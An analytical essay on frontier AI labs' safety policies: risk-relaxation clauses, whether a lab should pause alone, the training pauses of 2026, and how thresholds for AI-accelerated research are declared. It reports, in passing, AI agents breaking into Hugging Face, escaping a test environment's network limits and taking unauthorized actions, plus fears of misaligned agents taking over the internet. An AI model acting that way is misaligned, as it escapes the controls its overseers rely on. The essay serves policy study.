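OpenAI's rule against a meaningful increase in overall risk works if one company uses it once, but works badly if every company has it. Suppose an increase of 0.5 points in the risk of severe harm counts as meaningful. A careless outsider releases a model, and five labs respond by relaxing their safeguards one after another. Each lab adds 0.4 points, which the rule allows, but together they add 2 points.

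| Lab that relaxes | Increase since the previous lab relaxed | Increase since before any of them relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Every lab passes its own test and keeps its promise, yet the total rises by 2 points, four times what any of them would have called meaningful. A single company could reach the same total by relaxing a little at each of five successive reviews, if it measured each change against the level set at the previous review.

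The obvious fix is to measure the increase in risk from a fixed date and count every lab's concessions together. The second lab would then find a total increase of 0.8 and would have to keep its safeguards. But since only the first lab could relax its safeguards, each would have a reason to move first. The labs could avoid this by splitting the allowance of 0.5 equally, at 0.1 each, though they would need to agree on whom to include and how to measure the risk. Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so in practice a company is likely to rely on judgement, and five companies could each easily judge that one more small change doesn't matter.

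OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall. If the outsider's safeguards rate 2 on a scale of 10 and the five labs start at 8, all five could still drop to just above 2 under this rule. Under Google's approach to security, which accepts a match, they could drop to 2. In either case, the least careful company strongly influences the level for everybody, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared if careful developers paused alone.

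Anthropic's disclosure rule would make the accumulation easier to see. If all five labs published both the absolute and marginal risk of their models, readers would notice several companies describing the same large danger, with each saying its own models account for little of it.

### Hard cases

**An open-weight release.** If a company publishes the weights of a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and users soon remove its refusals, OpenAI's clause applies. The evidence is unusually good because anyone can download the model and test it. Since the rival's safeguards offer almost no protection, OpenAI can remain more protective with only modest safeguards.

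OpenAI would still have to consider who was likely to misuse each model. Running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some skill, while using a chatbot takes only a browser. If a filter is meant to stop novices, it may still prevent a good deal of harm after the weights are public. Google would face the same question, because it treats the marginal risk in its example as "likely low" without considering how easily people can use the other model.

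The release also can't be undone, because the old weights will remain in circulation even if the company protects its next model properly. A lab that relaxed its safeguards because of those weights could therefore argue for years that its reason still held. The model affects Anthropic's promises to delay only if it is highly capable. If it is, and its developer can't show that the risk is contained, Anthropic can no longer rely on all its competitors having strong safety measures.

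OpenAI's clause doesn't apply if a rival's model is below the High threshold. But suppose a rival has a barely High model with no safeguards, and OpenAI's model is Critical. The clause covers a rival system with "High or Critical capability" and doesn't require it to be as capable as OpenAI's. Read literally, it would let OpenAI begin the process of adjusting safeguards for its Critical model. The word "accordingly" and the test of overall risk ought to prevent this, since a much stronger model without adequate safeguards would add a new danger. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by requiring the two systems to be similarly capable, as Google's example does.

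Anthropic's policy best handles the case where rivals are well behind. If no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Waiting then sets Anthropic back relatively little and does the most good, because nobody else can yet offer the same capability. The promise expires as rivals catch up, and Anthropic decides when its lead is no longer "significant".

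Suppose a competitor has excellent safeguards but publishes almost nothing about them, perhaps because it thinks details would help attackers. OpenAI couldn't rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable protection, so its release clause would leave its own requirements unchanged. But its ordinary review of baseline risk relies on public evidence of rivals' safeguards, so OpenAI might wrongly conclude that the rival has none. Google could make the same mistake.

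Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's precautions applies only if it has strong evidence that the competitor is careful. If a careful competitor keeps its precautions secret, Anthropic is as free to go ahead as it would be if the competitor were reckless. Anthropic hopes that developers will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their precautions, and its policy gives them some reason to, since a competitor that proves it is careful may oblige Anthropic to slow down and match its precautions. But if several competitors are close to building highly capable models, Anthropic has to delay only if all of them provide that proof.

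## Should a lab promise to pause alone?

The three scenarios in Anthropic's current policy replaced a simpler promise. Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model, and if necessary pause its training, until the matching safeguards were ready. Many readers took this as a promise to pause even if no other lab did. The 2023 text supported that reading because it did not allow Anthropic to use rivals' actions as an excuse.

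### Anthropic's case against the old pledge

In its announcement of 24 February, Anthropic said that parts of its plan had failed. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards required at the highest levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

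These complaints rest on an argument against pausing alone. The policy states part of it, and Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has defended the rest in public. The argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so one lab's restraint may reduce it only a little. If the careful labs stop, the least careful set the pace of development. A lab that falls behind also loses its ability to do important safety research and to influence policy. Finally, a pledge with drastic consequences gives a lab a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold.

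Readers generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached its highest thresholds, which the company's leaders thought might well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

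Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that public goals will motivate staff as much as the threat of a delay did, but he calls this an open question. The threat had worked at least once. Both he and the company credit the old policy with making Anthropic build much stronger filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which proved difficult but achievable.

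### Whether a pause would move anyone else

Nobody disputes that the danger depends on all developers. The dispute is over whether one lab's pause would change what the others do.

A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, gave a numerical case against pausing alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your own lab builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when another lab in the race does, then pausing alone would make a good outcome less likely.

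That holds if the pause has no effect on anybody else. Suppose instead that it has a chance c of bringing about a coordinated slowdown, which would end well 95% of the time. Pausing now gives a chance of success of

0.95c + 0.60(1 − c),

which is above 80% only if c is greater than 57%. Few people would claim that much for a single company's gesture. But if the other labs are nearly as safe, with a 75% chance of success, then c needs to be only 25%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much safer the lab believes itself to be than its rivals, and every lab has reasons to flatter itself on that point.

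The best objection to Anthropic's argument is that a real pause would be a costly signal, which governments might believe after ignoring warnings from a company that kept selling the product it warned about. Karnofsky accepts that a pause could work this way in some circumstances, but in the climate of February 2026 he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and over-alarmist while helping its rivals raise money and hire staff. He added that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everybody stop, so stopping first might weaken the case for a general pause.

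The political climate has since changed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that a voter backlash against AI helped define the November midterm elections, and that the leader of the House Democrats had already called AI regulation a top priority. The same signal might be better received in 2027 than it would have been in February. The executive branch is less receptive. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused training in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

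Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. He didn't want them in the policy because he had very little confidence that anyone could define them well in advance. That is a reasonable argument for caution in drafting, but an unpublished list can't reassure the public or give a rival a reason to hold back, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has followed it.

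### The old policy already had an exit

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and waited to see whether it needed the release clause in its October 2024 footnote. The fear that careless labs would set the pace therefore doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic had to rewrite its policy.

Karnofsky had recommended exits of this kind since 2023, and he concedes that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong. His main reply is that in the years before any pause, a policy that demanded very low risk steered staff toward safeguards they couldn't finish in time, instead of more modest ones they could. A release clause doesn't help with this, because it takes effect only once the threshold is near.

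The reply explains why Anthropic wanted different goals, but it doesn't show that the company also had to give up the threat of delay. Anthropic could have promised to delay until it met the achievable goals. Karnofsky's objection to this applies to rigid promises in general. He thinks they can force a company to take very burdensome steps that reduce risk very little.

Using the footnote would also have been awkward, since Anthropic would have had to admit the danger from its own models just as it relaxed its safeguards. It avoided this by rewriting the policy in advance, though its risk reports preserve part of the duty to disclose that danger. Changing a promise early and in public also has some merit, because a lab that rewrites its policy the week before a dangerous model is due gives its critics more cause for suspicion.

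Some critics objected to the word "careful". They pointed out that a lab's actions are what make it careful, so a careful lab that speeds up to keep level with a reckless one has joined the labs that set the pace. Anthropic's floor of ASL-3 protections partly addresses this criticism, which still holds for any danger the floor doesn't cover.

### What a lab loses by falling behind

Anthropic's argument about influence is closely tied to what its chief executive, Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits a tension, because the method works better for the leading lab, but leading also speeds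 up the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He believes the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low, which would make this a poor trade. He also pointed to Amodei's concession in the essay that a lab that isn't in the lead can still pull others upwards, though less powerfully.

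Given that concession, the loss depends on how far behind the lab falls. A lab three months behind may recruit fewer people and get fewer meetings with ministers, but it still has some influence, while a lab three years behind might have none. The argument is therefore strong against the long pause Karnofsky had in mind but weak against a short one.

The research half of the argument has another problem. In his September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a lab that stopped training more capable models could keep doing useful safety work for a long time. It would still need money for computing power, and it would eventually be studying models that no longer resembled the ones causing the danger. But falling behind would hurt its sales much sooner than its research.

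If the consequences of stopping alone are too severe for any single company, the obvious step for a worried company is to press governments to stop everybody. In February critics complained that Anthropic was doing too little of this. They noted that Karnofsky's long defence admitted that society "can't leave this up to the companies" in only one sentence, deep in the text, and said it should have been the headline. Defenders answered that the industry-wide recommendations, the risk reports and the planned outside reviews were all meant to lay the groundwork for regulation.

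Anthropic became more vocal about slowing AI development during the year. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and that OpenAI had insisted the day before that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), Anthropic's chief executive compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In July, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement within hours of its publication.

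In November Amodei went further and outlined a law that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points. It was fair in February to complain that Anthropic was unwilling to do as much lobbying as its argument implied, but that complaint is much less fair now.

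### The temptation not to notice

Anthropic's remaining argument is about how a pledge to pause affects a lab's honesty before any pause happens, so it would hold even if pausing alone did a lot of good.

Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a lab privately believes its model has crossed a threshold while its rivals are going ahead. If it admits this, it has to pause and loses 10. If it denies it, it loses 5 in reputation if someone finds out, so it does better to deny it even if exposure is certain. Now suppose that an admission only obliges the lab to publish an embarrassing report, which would make it lose 1. The lab then does better to be honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 20%.

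Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, said that under the old policy it would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the requirements. He expects risk reports to be more candid now that a worrying conclusion has less severe consequences.

Anthropic's own history gives this some support. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 protections without having established that they were needed, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The burden of that caution was manageable, but nobody knows whether the company would have been as cautious if it had meant going a year without a new model.

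But candour is easier under the new policy because it has fewer consequences. If a lab reports that a model is dangerous and then releases it, the report protects people only if somebody else acts on it. An alternative would have been to keep the pause but let people who wouldn't lose from it judge whether it was needed. Anthropic has moved slightly in that direction by promising outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. At first it required this only for extremely capable models, partly because it wasn't sure that suitable reviewers would be available.

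### What people had been told

Much of the anger in February was about whether Anthropic had broken its word. One outside critic reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that the critic should hold the company accountable. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge.

Karnofsky answered that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He had always expected them to work mainly by giving companies internal targets and regulators something to copy. He wished the first version had not so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom and couldn't recall encountering such promises himself. Still, he guessed there was some truth in the complaints.

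Both accounts can be honest. Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments discusses escape clauses, but it first states the duty to delay without any condition, so a reader could reasonably have remembered only that part. Employees talking to worried outsiders had a strong incentive to stress the same part. In 1975 the Senate had a written record of what the government meant by its promise on tear gas, but the evidence here is mostly recollections of private conversations. A company that wants credit for a promise should accept the consequences of leaving its meaning unclear.

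Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, gave the revision a mixed verdict, partly because they thought the pledge had put Anthropic's reputation at stake, and dropping it removed that stake. If Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway, the public lost less than it seems and gained an accurate idea of what the company would do. Karnofsky more or less holds this view. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down substantially on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks regulators are better off knowing that.

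### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. After security incidents in July, Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with outside cyber tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

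In September Amodei explained why he had come to favour slowing down. He wrote that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

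OpenAI paused some training in August, then announced another pause on 25 September after one of its agents got around the network limits of a test environment. The second pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by its newest models but left ChatGPT and its services for developers running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. It said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

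Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's 23 October announcement that training had resumed. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), it had already restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. Those dates would put the start of the pause around 20 September, five days before the public heard of it.

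Anthropic followed on 30 November. Amodei's essay reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. CyberScoop wrongly applied the six weeks to the release instead of the pretraining.

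Anthropic also adopted a rule that it calls experimental. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 1 September |
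| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | About 11 days |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened controls |
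| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days |

### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese labs. A company could delay that long once, and perhaps twice, without losing its lead. Gaining one of the extra years Amodei hopes for would take almost nine such delays.

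The waiting rule slows research less than the length of the wait suggests. If Anthropic trains four frontier-advancing models a year, the rule will keep each one out of research on its successors for two weeks, or eight weeks in total. But staff and older models can continue that research during those weeks.

These descriptions of the sacrifice come from the company itself, which has an interest in making it sound large. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement. OpenAI's August pause is in some ways better evidence that a lab can bear the expense. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that between April and June, OpenAI had taken in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion. Investors were already complaining about slow growth. Altman nevertheless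 accepted that later releases would slip, though he still expected to launch a new model soon.

Some readers of both companies' announcements doubted that the pauses were real. They asked whether a lab might cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly, or a gap between runs that would have happened anyway. One LessWrong commenter thought Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using the time for later stages of training. Another replied that such a public statement, if false, would tempt someone inside the company to expose it.

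A pause is less likely to persuade governments of danger if labs often announce short pauses for reasons nobody can check. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a lab has found serious evidence of danger. Suppose also that a lab with such evidence pauses 60% of the time, and a lab without it pauses 5% of the time. A pause should then raise the officials' estimate to 75%. But if labs without such evidence pause 30% of the time, for technical reasons or good publicity, a pause should raise the estimate only to 33%.

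### Whether the careless set the pace

The events of these months are evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's February argument, that any lone slowdown is self-defeating. Two labs in close competition each stopped something valuable without waiting for the other to agree, and both stayed in the race. In November, Anthropic acted before any new incident forced it to, even though its own policy no longer required it to pause alone.

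These slowdowns are a poor test of the milder claim that a long pause would hand the lead to whoever cared least. Eleven days is too short for a rival to overtake anyone, and the six weeks won't be over until January. OpenAI had also lost perhaps four weeks since August by the time Anthropic delayed its pretraining, so Anthropic was giving up less ground to its main rival than six weeks implies. To refute the claim, a lab would have to stop long enough to be overtaken, and its rivals would then have to keep or improve their safeguards. No lab has tried this. Axios wrote of the two companies in September that "neither is stopping".

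There was some movement in the other direction. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, has recommended industry-wide steps similar to his offer to give evaluators access. Anthropic had adopted this easy measure first, but the recommendations may owe as much to the summer's incidents as to any company's example.

Each of these steps was also discretionary. Anthropic may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and OpenAI restarted when it felt confident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A rival deciding whether to hold back next spring learns little from Anthropic's delay of a model last November, because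 it doesn't know whether Anthropic would do so again.

The delays suggest how long a pause a lab could credibly promise to make alone. Suppose a lab loses 10 by pausing for a year while rivals go ahead, the loss grows evenly with time, and breaking the promise loses it 5, as before. The lab would keep a promise to pause for up to six months and break a promise to pause for longer. It would lose a little over 1 from a six-week pause. In reality, the loss probably jumps once a rival takes the lead, which could happen within a few months on Amodei's figures, so the limit may be much shorter. The old pledge had no limit and, by Karnofsky's estimate, might have required a pause of years.

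A lab can reasonably promise to delay alone for a fixed number of weeks, but it probably shouldn't expect anyone to believe an open-ended promise. The 14-day waiting rule is the closest example so far of a fixed promise. It has a stated length, applies to every model of a certain kind, and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic describes it as an experiment, and somebody will have to interpret "advances the frontier" each time.

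## Triggers and who declares them

A trigger is the event or finding that brings a promised duty into force or releases the company from it. In Anthropic's waiting rule, the trigger is that a model "advances the frontier". Its drafters must settle what to measure, who will declare that the trigger has been met, and what the company must then do. Drafters can easily concentrate on the measurement and neglect the other two. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, but its promises almost certainly did not require it to slow down.

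### Numbers and judgements

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is safer than presumed, but the Commission decides. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company and a regulator who both count properly should get about the same answer.

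Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. A later model may do more with less computing power, and a developer who dislikes the extra duties can plan a training run that stops just below the threshold. OpenAI's test of whether a model gives novices meaningful help is closer to what people fear, and a developer can't avoid it by trimming a training run. But honest experts can disagree about what counts as meaningful, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to accept the opinion that its model is below the threshold.

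Both kinds of trigger also need a burden of proof. If the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a model has crossed a line, a company that must act unless it can rule out a crossing will add safeguards, but one that must act only once it concludes that the model has crossed will do nothing. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, and OpenAI tightened security around Astra for the same reason. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is worded less cautiously, since it counts as met only "if we determine" that certain conditions hold.

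### Waiting to see, or acting on a forecast

A company can declare a crossing when it observes one or when it expects one. Waiting to observe one is easier to defend but can be slow, especially if the trigger is a change in the speed of progress.

Suppose a lab's models gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and on 1 January the pace doubles to 20. Scores are noisy, so the lab waits until its models are 5 points above the old trend before concluding that the pace has changed. They reach that point at the end of June. By then the models have gained 10 points, a full year's progress at the old pace, and much of the research behind the next models is already done.

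Acting on a forecast avoids the delay, but outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a company's expectations. A company that would rather not declare a trigger can sincerely hold a cautious forecast for months. A drafter who allows forecasts should therefore require the company to record them beforehand, with dates and probabilities, and to state what happens to its duties if one turns out wrong.

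### How Anthropic defined automated research

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The company watches AI research in particular because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. The same threshold defines the "highly capable" models covered by Anthropic's promises about competitors.

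In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one concerned the pace of progress, and Anthropic has since rewritten its test for that several times.

| Version | What has to happen in one year | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two years' growth in effective training compute | The average for 2018 to 2024 |
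| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of AI progress | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Two years of progress in overall capabilities | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Two years of progress in overall capabilities | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. For version 2.1, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one year meant a roughly thousandfold rise. The worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) assumes that computing power and efficiency each rise threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 9-fold a year, and doubling that rate means 81-fold growth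 in a year. The example is only an illustration, but if its figures are roughly right, the April test was much easier to meet than the old one.

The July revision made the test harder again. Suppose Anthropic expects that its models would gain 10 points a year without AI's help, and that its best sustained stretch before AI began helping was 13 points a year. A pace of 22 would satisfy the April test, which requires 20, but not the July test, which requires 26. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a sustained stretch as one lasting at least three model generations.

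A doubling counts only if it is plausible that a substantial part of it comes from automating research or engineering, and not from extra staff or computers. In April the trend only had to be one that "could lead" to still greater acceleration, but from July it had to seem likely to do so. This wording leaves Anthropic plenty of room for judgement, even though the test appears to contain a number.

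The test also does not measure whether researchers have become twice as productive. Anthropic notes that doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A researcher who can write code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run.

### From "less than 2" to 1.97

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from a large acceleration of research short of full automation.

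Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put more weight on acceleration. The company concluded that it had not met the threshold but was less sure than before. Its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Models had become too good at the tasks for the scores to separate them. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2.

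METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was more hesitant. The company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

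In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of 1.97 than "less than 2", which is true but misleading for most purposes.

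For the July models, the burden of proof probably mattered more than who made the decision. An outside evaluator with the power to declare a crossing would probably have reached the same answer as Anthropic did in August, if the rule was based on which answer was more likely. A rule that applied unless Anthropic could rule out a crossing would have led to the opposite answer.

The review was also slow. METR published it 113 days after the date it assessed. If progress was running at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models advanced as much in that time as they previously would have in more than seven months.

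### What METR measured in the autumn

Alongside the review, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees, without payment from the company. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

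METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | How many times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
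| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of models and statistical assumptions matters about as much, and METR thought most alternatives fitted the data equally well. Anthropic had also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was. The measurement was too imprecise to settle whether the pace had reached 2.0.

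Even an exact doubling would not necessarily have met Anthropic's test, because METR compared the pace of progress with the past, while the policy compares it with what the pace would be without AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. Twice the old rate is only 1.67 times that, and meeting the test would take 2.4 times the old rate.

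METR's judgement concerned well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade, but this limit is easily overlooked. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. It is less certain how much the gains help with open-ended research. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

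Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A trigger that depends on a particular test needs a rule for what happens when the test stops working. One cautious rule would treat the threshold as met until the company has a replacement test that can show otherwise.

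### A declaration in a prospectus

Anthropic changed its answer in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public, and warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment of 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

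Anthropic filed a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the wording of all three documents and found that Anthropic now said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It had removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

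The system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was judging one existing model in the system card and forecasting where its research was heading in the prospectus.

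We can only guess why the news came out in a prospectus. US law makes a company liable to investors for important false statements or omissions in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to want the news there. Companies face less of this legal pressure when they write a safety framework, and one that wants its declarations to be credible might deliberately repeat them in documents where it can be held liable for errors.

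Anthropic had financial reasons both for and against declaring that the threshold had been reached. Its commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so a slowdown would be costly. But faster research was also part of what it was selling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. A week after the declaration, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Reaching a threshold meant as a warning can also be good news for shareholders, which makes a company more willing to announce it but no more willing to slow down.

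### What the declaration changed

Under its policy, once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects and log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to systematically test its models for harmful tendencies. It aims to become better at bypassing its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try, and to report on all this work with outside review. These measures are substantial but do not include a pause.

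The industry-wide recommendations at this threshold are much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could do little to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard unilaterally. It said in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its declaration.

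The declaration could have triggered Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead. That promise has two conditions, and Anthropic arguably met the first by reaching the threshold. The second is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

The public rankings provide no such evidence. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capabilities index, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Anthropic's on that index in mid-November. Rankings of released models can miss a lead inside a company, and Anthropic may be automating research faster than OpenAI is. But Amodei himself puts the leading American labs only a few months apart. On this evidence, Anthropic would probably be right to conclude that the promise doesn't apply. Its later decision to delay training its next model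 was voluntary.

The burden of proof again matters, because Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain about rivals. If the policy had instead required a delay unless there was clear evidence that a rival was close, Anthropic would have had to produce that evidence in November. A rough tie in the rankings might well have been enough, but the public would have seen the reasoning.

The policy's drafting adds to the doubt, because it uses the threshold to define a highly capable model, but a company can meet the threshold through a trend across several models. Anthropic has now met the threshold while maintaining that its newest released model does not, so it is unclear which model, if any, it would have to delay. The policy should name one, such as the next model that Anthropic plans to train or use for its own research.

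### What critics made of it

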